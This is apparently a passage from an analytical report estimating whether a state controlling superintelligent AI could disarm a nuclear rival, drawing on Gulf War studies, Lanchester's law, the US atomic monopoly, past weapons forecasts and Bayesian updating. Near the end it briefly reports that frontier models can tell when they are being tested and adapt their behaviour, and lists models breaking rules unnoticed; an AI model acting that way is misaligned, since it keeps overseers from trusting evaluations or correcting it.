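The simulations also offer some support for the claim that superweapons could be decisive. An Iraqi force that corrected only one of its two errors did hardly any better, even though it was modeled as fighting as well as Americans in every other way. Biddle concluded that the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can safely make. A superintelligent attacker might find a fatal mistake in almost any human army.

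### What his critics said

Three replies followed in 1997, and Biddle answered them in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press thought that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin, Press said, Iraqi tanks could not pierce the armour of American M1 tanks even at close range. Biddle replied that repelling an attack is much easier than attacking a prepared position. He also calculated that at least 76 Iraqi tanks at Wadi al-Batin scored at most 11 hits but still knocked out four M1s, all from the side or rear, so better gunners would have destroyed more.

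The other critics gave more credit to air power. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that bombing had left the Iraqis blind and pinned down, and that Biddle relied on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle pointed out that the Iraqis had moved some 1,200 armoured vehicles into the coalition's path after the ground war began. The Iraqis had also fought nearly as badly against Iran in the 1980s, when they faced no serious threat from the air. A later article, *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (Press 2001), also rejected the view that air power had decided the war, and stressed the better training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

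Biddle has the stronger argument about casualties, but he addressed only that question. He never doubted that the coalition would win, so his work doesn't show that a competent Iraq could have kept Kuwait. In the 1997 commentary he also accepted that an army with grossly inferior weapons would be helpless, and that a hundred years of weapons development would matter. Aschenbrenner predicts a gap of about that size. So Biddle's argument is strong evidence that a lead of 20 to 30 years doesn't guarantee an easy victory over a skilled enemy, but weak evidence about a lead of a century.

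Nuclear forces send submarines to sea and launchers out on patrol for the same reason that armies dig in. Launchers parked in garrisons are about as exposed as tanks behind piles of sand. Russia and China know this and have had decades to think about a disarming strike, whereas the Republican Guard failed to do what any Western army does within hours of occupying a position.

AI could also change who has the skill. Biddle treats skill as something armies build slowly through training, but a state with a program that fights well could copy it into every drone it owns. The leading state would then have both the technology and the skill. The weaker side would gain too, because its commanders could get advice to dig in and post a lookout even from an AI several years behind the best. Simple mistakes like Iraq's would probably become rarer, and an attacker would have to find subtler ones.

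### Weisiger's limits, with a bigger gap

Weisiger, writing for Perry World House, argues that because enemies respond to each other, the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people expect. Most steps in his argument concern AGI used against another advanced military, so each step needs to be tested against the larger gap between the two sides that superintelligence might create.

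He first argues that a sensible enemy varies what it does, so even a perfect intelligence will often guess wrong. The French and British could have cut off and encircled the German army that defeated France in 1940 if they had understood its plan sooner, even though that plan now looks like genius. An AI could choose the plan with the best odds and still lose.

Random choices by a defender limit the advantage of intelligence much more than the advantage of numbers. If a commander hides at random in one of ten places and the attacker can strike only one, the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of success, however clever it is. An attacker with enough drones to strike all ten doesn't need to guess. Neither does one whose sensors can reveal the hiding place after the commander has chosen it.

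Weisiger next considers prepared defences. Modern armies spread out, hide, and give up ground to gain time, and he argues that even the cheapest way through them is expensive. A machine that reacts faster than people doesn't automatically escape this problem. But he concedes that swarms of very fast drones could overwhelm local defences, and that what makes attacks so difficult today might then no longer apply. If the gap is large, then, his case depends mainly on the enemy's ability to respond and on the cost of replacing what it destroys.

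As drones became more important in the war in Ukraine, both sides responded by investing in jamming and simple nets. When Scharre (2024) described the war in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, human pilots were still flying most of the drones remotely, so jamming the radio link made a drone useless. A drone that finds its own target doesn't need the link. AI would therefore defeat jamming but not nets, which stop autonomous drones as well as piloted ones.

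Russia and Ukraine can also copy each other within months, because neither is far ahead. Iraq in 1991 is a better guide to what happens when one side is far ahead. Iraqi crews responded to the bombing by leaving their tanks and sheltering elsewhere. This saved lives at first, but it left many tanks empty when the American ground attack came. An army that faces several new weapons at once may make itself more vulnerable to one by protecting itself from another.

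### Billions of drones

The last military limit is how quickly lost weapons can be replaced. Weisiger expects an enemy to concentrate its attacks on any system that gives the other side an advantage, and to destroy so many that the rate of resupply becomes a constraint. This limit would matter less if, as Aschenbrenner expects, robot factories build billions of drones.

Numbers matter a great deal in this kind of fighting. RAND's 2026 study of AI and warfare, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), uses a model from the First World War called Lanchester's square law. In this model, a force's strength is

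*q* × *n*²,

where *n* is the number of weapons and *q* is how quickly each one destroys enemy weapons. Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example from the study in which 300 autonomous fighters face 950 cheap drones. Each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. A side's strength is the lethality of each unit times the square of the number of units, so the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, with about 300 left when the last fighter is destroyed.

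Germany's first jet fighter had roughly a ninefold advantage over the American Mustang in 1945. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team thinks this is probably about as large as such an advantage can get against a sophisticated opponent. Believers in superintelligence would reject that limit, and one case from 1945 is weak evidence for it. But under the model, to beat ten times as many weapons, each of the leader's weapons would have to be 100 times as good.

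If the leading state has more weapons as well as better ones, its advantage is much larger. With ten times as many drones, each three times as good, it would be 300 times as strong. No ordinary army could survive that for long, so mass production is the best answer to Weisiger's point about replacement. However, the leading state has to build the factories before its lead runs out, and China may have more factories. If China could build three times as many drones as the United States, American drones would have to be nine times as good to match China's strength.

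Lanchester's law also assumes that each side can see and shoot at the other. Even if a fleet of drones destroyed the Russian army in a week, any submarine it couldn't find could still launch its missiles. For this reason, Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike. But he assumes that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, which is the point Pimpale disputes, so Weisiger's essay is not independent evidence against such a strike.

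### Armies that can use what they buy

An army that buys new weapons still has to learn to use them well. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND study concludes that exploiting AI will be as much an organisational problem as a technical one, and that the advantage might go to the side that handles the transition best. The American armed forces have long preferred small numbers of very expensive weapons. To use AI well, they might have to buy cheap drones in bulk, accept losing many of them, and take deception much more seriously. A country with slightly worse AI but fewer old habits to change could therefore end up with the better army.

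The study also predicts that armies will keep mission command, in which senior officers set the aims and local units decide how to achieve them. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't. AI would make both smarter, but it would not give either the other's information. Even a brilliant planner's plan is therefore fragile if it needs every part of a force to act on the same accurate picture.

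History suggests that armed forces may be slow to reorganise around a new technology after acquiring it. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI with electricity, whose military importance even the best observers couldn't foresee twenty years after the dynamo arrived. On the same timetable, AI would take until around the 2050s to transform armed forces. That date now looks late for AI in general, since NATO already had an AI command system in full service in 2026, but the comparison is still a reason to expect some delay. The Pentagon wants to move quickly, but *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks, using autonomous drones as the test case.

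Superintelligence could remove some of these obstacles. Autonomous aircraft don't need trained pilots, and a state can store them for years like missiles. A government could also build a new force around machines without reorganizing the old one. Slow adoption is therefore a better argument against the quick transformation of a whole army than against one secret weapon, because a few thousand specialists might be enough to operate it.

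### What winning would bring

Weisiger's final step concerns whether military power can achieve political goals. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not establish the government it wanted in either country. He doubts that AI propaganda would help, because no message, however well written, persuades people to act against their core interests. People might even resist harder if they believed an enemy's AI had produced the messages.

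This step is weaker when the military gap is very large. Human soldiers are expensive and voters dislike losing them, which limits how long a democracy will occupy a country. *Situational Awareness* describes a hypothetical dictator with millions of robot police and an AI that checks each citizen for dissent. A conqueror willing to use such methods might hold territory that the United States could not. But it would have to conquer the territory first, and a nuclear power could threaten to retaliate long before the occupation began.

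### When only one country had the bomb

The closest precedent for one state alone holding a decisive new weapon is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union's first nuclear test in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, so in that respect the United States was better placed than the first owner of superintelligence would be.

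The United States gained some things from its nuclear monopoly. The bombs helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese forces. The monopoly also made American leaders more willing to cut their armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million in two years while still promising to protect Western Europe. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack there, but nobody can show that Stalin was planning one.

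The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not make the Soviet Union obey. Moscow tightened its control over Eastern Europe and refused an American plan for international control of atomic energy. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a signal, but those particular aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

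One reason is that the United States had very few atomic bombs, about 9 in the middle of 1946 and about 50 two years later. A trained team needed roughly two days to assemble each one, and slow bombers would have had to carry it past Soviet defences. In May 1949 a committee led by the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself force a surrender, and that Soviet troops could still advance into Western Europe.

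People who expect AI superweapons can fairly object that superintelligence would bring far more than 50 crude bombs, along with the means to deliver them. We therefore can't infer from the US atomic monopoly what a state with thousands of reliable weapons and working defenses could gain. But the monopoly does show that a revolutionary weapon can be too scarce to settle a war for several years, and the same could be true of any weapon that has to be made in new factories.

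The United States held back during its nuclear monopoly partly by choice, not only because it had few bombs. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, for example, thought the West should threaten war to make Moscow accept international control of the bomb. President Truman didn't issue such an ultimatum, even as the stockpile grew. A Soviet leader in his place might have chosen differently, so a forecast about superintelligence has to consider who would own it as well as what it could do.

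## Using the record of past weapons forecasts

People who expect AI to produce decisive weapons can cite the atomic bomb, which eminent physicists had dismissed only a few years before it worked, while sceptics can cite many wonder weapons that disappointed. Muehlhauser (2019) noticed the same habit of picking convenient anecdotes in arguments about forecasting generally, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. A fairer method is to estimate how often claims of a given kind come true from a set of past cases, called a reference class, that the forecaster chooses before checking how those cases turned out.

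A superweapon forecast predicts both that the weapon will appear and that it will be decisive, and the track record for each kind of prediction needs to be judged separately. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and specialists did no better in their own field than anyone else. An engineer who correctly predicts that a rocket will fly may therefore have no special insight into whether it will win a war.

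### How often forecast technologies appear

The most encouraging figures come from Kott and Perconti, the two US Army researchers who counted a technology as having arrived once it reached TRL 8. They drew 81 statements about 2020 from five very different sources published in the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 separate judgements of these statements, on a scale from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true", and the average was 0.76. Looser measures gave higher figures, with about 81 per cent of the statements at least half true and 89 per cent pointing to a line of research that was still promising. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a summary for the NATO Defense College, therefore puts the accuracy at "76% or better".

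Forecasts about information did much better than forecasts about physical effects. The 38 statements about sensing, cyberwarfare and command averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. Statements about sensing alone scored 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at targets in plain view, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored 0.50.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) found a similar split in a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications came true, but fewer than half did in each of the other fields. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable when Kahn and Wiener wrote in 1967, so a forecaster only had to extend the trend.

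The 76 per cent figure can't serve as a starting probability for a claim about disarming Russia. Kott and Perconti left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything strictly naval or strictly in the air, and all strategic questions. Sensing forecasts did best, but they were about such things as helmet cameras and radar that works through jungle leaves, so their success doesn't show that AI will find submarines. The TRL 8 standard also didn't account for an enemy who was trying to hide.

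### How scoring changes the answer

Another well-known study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013), found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. By Kott and Perconti's account, 38 to 39 per cent of its forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and only 14 per cent of longer ones. Much of the difference from 76 per cent comes from the definition of success. Fye et al. counted a forecast as a success only if the event came no more than 30 per cent early or late, measured against the time between the forecast and the predicted date.

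Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020. The 30 per cent rule allows seven and a half years either side, from the middle of 2012 to the middle of 2027. The table applies that rule and two of Kott and Perconti's measures to the same forecast.

| What happens | Within 30 per cent of the forecast period | Working by 2020 | Promising line of research |
|---|---|---|---|
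| It works in 2008 | Failure | Success | Success |
| It works in 2018 | Success | Success | Success |
| It works in 2024 | Success | Failure | Success |
| It never works, but laboratories keep making progress | Failure | Failure | Success |

A follow-up study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), shows how large the effect can be. It applied the 30 per cent rule to 423 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Of these, 152 (36 per cent) came true within the allowed period, but 236 (56 per cent) came true at some date. Accuracy did not decline with longer time horizons, as forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded 37 per cent of the time and ten-year forecasts 34 per cent. The 14 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence that long-range forecasts nearly always fail.

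The choice of forecasts also matters. Kott and Perconti's list includes "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which was a safe prediction in the 1990s. It also includes forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected lasers on aircraft to destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or vehicles. A reader in 1999 who knew that such forecasts would average 76 per cent accuracy still wouldn't have known which to believe.

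Kott and Perconti also rewrote hedged forecasts as definite ones, so their study can't show whether the forecasters' confidence was justified. Kahn and Wiener did indicate how sure they were. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the most natural reading of their book is that they expected 90 to 95 of their 100 innovations to arrive. About 45 did. Albright's judges rated cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence among the four worst forecasts, alongside human hibernation.

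### Four weapons that fell short

**Strategic bombing.** Between the wars, many people in Britain thought bombers could end a war within weeks. Marshal Foch, who had led the Allied armies in 1918, said air attack might crush a nation's morale until its government was disarmed. Stanley Baldwin said "the bomber will always get through" in a 1932 House of Commons debate on disarmament, but advocates of air power often used the line to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon, according to *The Air Threat*, which reprints the speech.

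British officials tried to estimate how many casualties bombing would cause. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of British social policy in the war, describes how the Air Staff assumed in 1924 that each ton of bombs would kill or injure 50 people, a figure based on German raids in 1917–18. For more than a decade, planners multiplied it by ever larger estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure had come from. One estimate was 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured in 60 days. A group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

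The planners' forecast was tested in 1940. *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of the same history, puts British civilian deaths at about 60,000 for the whole war, a tenth of what planners had expected in two months. Each ton of bombs on a large city killed or injured 15 to 20 people. Shelters and evacuation account for part of the difference, but the planners had also chosen their cases badly. German raids across Britain in the First World War had caused an average of about 16 casualties per ton. A planner who had used that average would have come close to the actual rate, though perhaps partly by luck.

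The same planners underestimated the damage to homes. Bombing drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed. Later in the war the Allies bombed Germany far more heavily and crippled its fuel supply, but their armies still had to fight their way in. The bomber appeared and did enormous harm, but it did not produce the quick collapse that Foch had imagined.

Germany built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and nobody could stop it in flight. Walter Dornberger, the general who ran the programme, recalled Hitler saying in 1943 that humanity would be unable to endure war with such weapons. Hitler wanted a ten-ton warhead, but the engineers could give him only one ton.

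*Arithmetic of Stress* records 1,054 V-2 rockets landing in Britain over seven months, 518 of them in the London area. They killed about 2,700 people, or between two and three per rocket. Germany fired some 3,000 V-2s in all, many at Antwerp, so the whole campaign delivered roughly 3,000 tons. British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons in a single raid on Dortmund in March 1945. The historian Michael Neufeld estimated that the V-2 programme burdened the German economy about as much as the atomic bomb burdened the much larger American one.

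Anyone who knew the payload could have done this calculation in 1943. But it would have been a mistake to dismiss rockets altogether. Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years (Kott, 2019, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*). The Soviet Union tested one in 1957, and with a nuclear warhead a missile no longer had to be accurate or cheap. A device that fails on its own can become formidable in combination with another, so the V-2's failure is evidence against Hitler's claims for it but not against missiles in general.

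In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The boldest proposal in the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion in space, which would send out many beams, each aimed at a different missile. Edward Teller, the physicist who championed it, told senior officials in December 1984 that one device the size of an executive desk might be able to shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force.

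The designers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could at least test the principle with underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. Early results looked good. Then physicists at Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, found that the instruments made the beam look brighter than it was. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, had already objected that Teller was promising too much. The government abandoned the laser in the early 1990s.

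In 1987 a study group of the American Physical Society, with access to secret research, reviewed all the proposed directed-energy weapons, meaning lasers and particle beams. It found that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The group estimated that, even in the best case, it would take ten years or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work and survive an attack. Much of the basic physics of the X-ray laser still needed confirmation. Officials in the missile defence programme called the report too pessimistic.

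Congress could tell from the hundredfold gap how far the weapon was from working, which it could not tell from Teller's letters. A gap that size doesn't prove a weapon is impossible, since computers have improved by larger factors. By 1993 the programme had cost about $30 billion and had put no beam weapon into service. Lasers have since shot down drones at short range, a much easier task.

In 1990 Teller and his colleague Gregory Canavan argued that Brilliant Pebbles, the interceptor satellites that replaced beams as the programme's main hope, would cost less than the missiles they stopped. They assumed that a Soviet SS-18 missile would take about 600 seconds to finish releasing its warheads. But Stein and colleagues used data on a Russian space rocket with the same stages and estimated that the useful time was under 360 seconds. If an interceptor leaves 30 seconds after the missile's launch,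 this cuts its flying time from 570 seconds to 330, and the defender needs about three times as many satellites.

**The hafnium bomb.** A gram of one long-lived form of the metal hafnium stores about as much energy as 300 kilograms of TNT, and normally releases it over decades. In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made it release the energy faster. Enthusiasts began to talk about a grenade as powerful as a small nuclear weapon, and the Pentagon suggested in a list of critical technologies that such materials might revolutionise warfare.

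In 2001 physicists from Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos repeated the experiment with far more intense X-rays and saw no effect. The Pentagon's research agency stayed interested for several more years, until Congress cut off the money. The figure for the energy stored in the hafnium was correct and undisputed, which made the idea sound better supported than it was. But the claim depended on the trigger, which other laboratories could not reproduce.

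### The weapon that experts underestimated

Rutherford had a sound reason for calling atomic power "moonshine" in September 1933. Experimenters had to fire enormous numbers of particles to hit one nucleus, so they put in far more energy than they got out. Szilard's chain reaction would avoid this problem if some element gave off more neutrons than it absorbed, but he didn't know which element would and spent years investigating the wrong ones. Until chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, the case for an atomic bomb was only an argument that one was possible.

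Even then, most physicists thought a bomb would need tons of uranium and be too heavy for any aircraft. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated how much a bomb would need if it used only uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily, and arrived at about a kilogram. In a memorandum of a few pages they estimated the size of the explosion, warned about radiation and proposed a way to separate the uranium-235. They also foresaw deterrence, writing that no shelter would give protection and that the best reply to such a bomb was the threat to use another.

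Their estimate of one kilogram was far too low because they had to guess how readily uranium-235 splits. Other physicists could measure this, and a British committee code-named MAUD organised the work. Its members said they had started with more scepticism than belief. In July 1941 they reported that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. They put the cost of a plant at about £5 million and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

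The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and in August dropped one on Hiroshima with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT. The American project had cost about $2 billion, roughly 100 times MAUD's estimate for its plant, though the money paid for several plants and a second type of bomb. MAUD was right that a bomb would work, but its date was about a year and a half too early and its cost estimate was far too low. If even a forecast this good missed the cost by that much, an AI-designed weapon with sound physics could still be unaffordable.

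Frisch and Peierls began with a reaction that several laboratories had already reproduced. Only a few quantities were unknown, and an unfavorable value for any of them could have ended the project. Although the work was secret, as the X-ray laser was, American scientists reviewed the British findings independently before their government committed to building a bomb. The forecasters' eminence doesn't explain why this forecast succeeded, since Teller was eminent too.

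The atomic bomb also had an easier military task than Reagan's missile shield. One aircraft had to reach one city, and the enemy could not change the physics that made the bomb work. The shield had to stop thousands of warheads from a country that would spend years looking for ways around it. Using AI to disarm Russia would be much more like building the shield than the bomb, because success depends on how Russia responds.

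Proponents can reply that a superintelligence might write an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, describing in a few pages a mechanism that nobody had considered. Other scientists could then check the calculation, and a government should take the result seriously long before anyone built the weapon. In 1940, someone who waited for a working bomb would have ignored the best evidence available. Nobody has yet published anything comparable for a weapon that could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

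### Which cases to count

Of these five weapons, the bomber, the V-2 and the atomic bomb were built. Only the atomic bomb has a good claim to have been decisive, and even that claim is disputed. Counting it as a success gives a rate of 20 per cent, but that figure is almost useless because the cases were chosen for being famous. If historians found ten more failures, the rate would fall to 7 per cent, and if they instead found three forgotten successes, it would rise to 50 per cent.

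The record probably omits both dull failures and secret successes. A bomb set off by a dental X-ray machine makes a better story than a project that a ministry quietly cancelled. Successes can also stay hidden, as Britain's wartime reading of German ciphers did until the 1970s. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared without being forecast. This gap matters because failing to foresee a weapon can hurt a country as much as wasting money on one that never arrives.

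A better list would select weapons by a rule that ignores how they turned out. For example, it could include every weapon on which a great power spent a substantial share of its military research budget between 1900 and 2000 because officials expected it to decide a war. Two historians could then score each weapon separately on whether it appeared and on whether it was decisive in the way officials had claimed. The list would miss programmes that are still secret, and the military evidence might be limited. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, argues that even for land warfare, the most common kind, the data are inadequate for good forecasting.

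A narrower class would contain only attempts to defeat another state's nuclear deterrent. No state has ever carried out a disarming strike on a nuclear power, but this apparent success rate of zero is weak evidence about capability, because leaders have strong reasons not to try even if they might succeed. For decades, such a list would also have omitted America's tracking of Soviet submarines. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, so an analyst should try more than one class and see how much the answer changes.

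### The case for using industrial revolutions

A more basic objection to all of these lists is that superintelligence would be a source of new weapons, whereas a weapon like the V-2 could not design a better rocket. On this view, superintelligence belongs in no class of past weapons, and the nearest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which changed how quickly every kind of weapon improved.

Kott offers some evidence of how large that change was. He measured how much energy guns, tanks and other direct-fire weapons could send at a target per second, for each kilogram of the whole system including its crew. This figure doubled about every 60 years from 1300 to the 1830s, and about every 15 years since then. Societies that missed the change suffered terribly. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost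 fewer than 50 of its own men.

An industrial lead was less decisive between great powers than it was against Sudan in 1898. In the Crimean War, Britain and France fought a much less industrial Russia, took nearly a year to capture the naval base of Sevastopol, and then settled for limited terms. Britain industrialised first but never dominated Europe, because its rivals bought or copied its machines. Japan began its drive to industrialise after 1868 and defeated Russia in 1905. China today is closer to these rivals than to Sudan, since it has a large AI industry and nuclear weapons.

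Believers can answer that the next revolution would be much faster, leaving rivals no time to copy the leader. By a rough calculation from Kott's curve, if AI made weapons improve ten times as fast, the energy figure would double every year and a half. A two-year lead would then make the leader's weapons about 2.5 times as powerful, which is a serious advantage but of a kind that armies have overcome before. A ten-year lead would make them about 100 times as powerful, which might well be overwhelming in a conventional war. But the curve covers only direct-fire weapons on land. It leaves out the atomic bomb, and a superintelligence might also find another kind of weapon that it doesn't cover.

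The Industrial Revolution is also a single case, or two or three if electricity and computing count separately, which is too few to give a frequency. It is more useful for judging how much a leading state's general military power might grow. The poor record of wonder weapons still applies to whether a particular device could disarm a nuclear rival. Superintelligence might produce twenty serious candidates where the Cold War produced two or three, but the larger number would help much less if most of them failed for the same reason, such as being unable to find a submarine on patrol.

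## Reaching a probability and deciding how to act on it

An analyst who tests a claim against physics, cost, timetable, countermeasures and military effect ends up with a separate judgement on each. A government needs one probability for the whole claim, and then has to choose a policy. The probabilities below illustrate the method and don't come from measurements.

### Combining the premises

Suppose the United States controls a superintelligent AI and wants to be able to disarm Russia. It would still need a long enough lead, much faster weapons research, weapons that work, factories that can build enough of them, and a Russian response that comes too late. If each of the five conditions has a 40 per cent chance of being met and they are independent, the chance that all five are met is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent.

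But very fast AI progress would make every one of the conditions more likely, so they are not independent. Suppose such progress has a 20 per cent chance, and each condition would then have an 80 per cent chance of holding. With slower progress, each has a 30 per cent chance. The average for each condition is still 40 per cent, but the chance that all five hold is now

0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.3⁵,

which is about 7 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the futures with very fast progress.

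A long chain of premises can therefore lead a sceptic to an estimate that is too low. Someone who considers the fifth condition alone will give it a 40 per cent chance. But if the first four have already come true, progress has very probably been fast, and the fifth then has a 76 per cent chance. A sceptic can also lower the estimate by splitting the premises into smaller steps. If five independent conditions are each split into two steps, each step must have a chance of about 63 per cent to keep the total at 1 per cent. Someone who gives all ten steps a moderate-sounding 50 per cent gets a total of 0.1 per cent without learning anything new about the weapon.

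Vivid detail misleads believers in the other direction, making them overestimate the probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Similarly, a story in which satellites spot a submarine's wake, drones follow the submarine and lasers pick out the decoys may seem more likely than the bare claim that the United States disarms Russia, even though every added detail is another thing that has to go right.

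Changing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matter.

| Change to the example | Chance that all five conditions hold |
|---|---|
| None | 7 per cent |
| Very fast progress has a 5 per cent chance | 2 per cent |
| Very fast progress has a 40 per cent chance | 13 per cent |
| With slower progress, each condition has a 40 per cent chance | 7 per cent |
| With very fast progress, each condition has a 60 per cent chance | 2 per cent |
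| Even with very fast progress, the weapons have only a 30 per cent chance of working | 3 per cent |

The answer depends almost entirely on how likely very fast progress is and what it would achieve, and these are the points in dispute. The last row best fits the evidence on submarines, because faster research doesn't extend the reach of a submarine's magnetic field. It also fits the poor record of past wonder weapons.

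### Other routes, including unforeseen ones

These five conditions describe one route to disarming Russia, a strike backed by a missile shield. An analyst should also consider other routes. Suppose the strike has a 3 per cent chance of working, a cyberattack that stops retaliation has a 1 per cent chance, and weapons that nobody has thought of have 2 per cent between them. If no two routes would work in the same future, the chance that at least one works is 6 per cent. If the other routes would work only in futures where the strike also works, the chance is 3 per cent. Fast progress would help all the routes, so they would sometimes succeed together, and the chance lies between 3 and 6 per cent. Suppose the analyst settles on 5 per cent.

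When someone names a new device, the analyst should take its probability from the reserve for unforeseen weapons instead of adding it to the total. The analyst should increase the reserve only on more general evidence, for example if AI designs several weapons that experts had thought impossible and they pass their tests.

### Updating the estimate

Under Bayes' rule, new evidence should change the estimate according to how much more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a navy follows one of its own quiet submarines for a month while the crew tries to evade tracking, and the analyst thinks such a success is three times as likely if the claim is true. If the estimate was 5 per cent beforehand, the odds in favour of the claim were 1 to 19. The evidence raises them to 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14 per cent.

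Out of 1,000 possible futures, the claim is true in 50, and the trial succeeds in 60 per cent of those, or 30. The claim is false in the other 950, and the trial succeeds in 20 per cent of those, or 190. Of the 220 futures with a successful trial, the claim is true in 30. If the navy holds the trial and it fails, the estimate falls from 5 to just under 3 per cent.

Two newspaper reports of one trial are a single piece of evidence. An analyst who counted them separately would reach 32 per cent.

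It is best to choose the observations before anyone has a reason to explain them away. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the RAND exercise Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a durable advantage. A list of observations tied to the premises would help it do that.

| Premise | Should raise the estimate | Should lower the estimate |
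|---|---|---|
| The state controls its AI | Developers correctly predict how new models behave outside tests | Models keep breaking rules in ways their developers miss |
| Its lead is long enough | The gap between the best American and Chinese models grows from months to years | Theft or copying closes each gap within months |
| AI speeds up weapons research | New satellites or missiles go from design to service in a fraction of the usual time | Design work speeds up but delivery dates don't change |
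| The weapons work | A navy follows quiet submarines for weeks despite countermeasures | Cheap decoys keep defeating new sensors |
| The state builds enough of them | Signed contracts put an orbital interceptor near $200,000 | Interceptors still cost millions each in mass production |
| The rival responds too late | Its launchers stay in garrison while the leader builds sensors and interceptors | It covers roads, disperses launchers and sends more submarines to sea |
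| The result is politically useful | A nuclear-armed state gives way on a vital matter for fear of a disarming strike | Nuclear-armed states keep refusing such demands as the gap grows |

There is already some evidence on the first premise. Rendall and colleagues write that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour. This makes it harder to know whether a state would control a more powerful system.

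Some observations give reasons both to raise and to lower the estimate. A rival that sends its submarines to sea becomes harder to disarm, but it may have done so because its spies learned of a working sensor. Other news should hardly change the estimate. A company's prediction about its next model, for example, is about equally likely whether or not anyone can find a submarine.

### Reporting the estimate

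A bare figure of 5 per cent tells a minister very little. The report should give a range, name the premise that matters most, and say what would change the author's mind. It should also disclose any interest the author has in the answer. The estimate in this example might read:

> If the United States controls superintelligence by 2030, it has about a 5 per cent chance of being able to disarm Russia by the end of 2035. The plausible range is 1 to 8 per cent. The estimate depends most on how likely very fast AI progress is. A month-long trial in which a navy followed a quiet submarine despite countermeasures would raise the estimate to about 14 per cent. The author advises a company that makes sonar.

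The range comes from varying the chance of very fast progress between 5 and 40 per cent, and from either ignoring the other routes or counting them in full. The estimate is also conditional on the United States controlling superintelligence by 2030. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the overall chance that it disarms Russia in this way is half as large. Two analysts can appear to disagree when only one of them has included this step.

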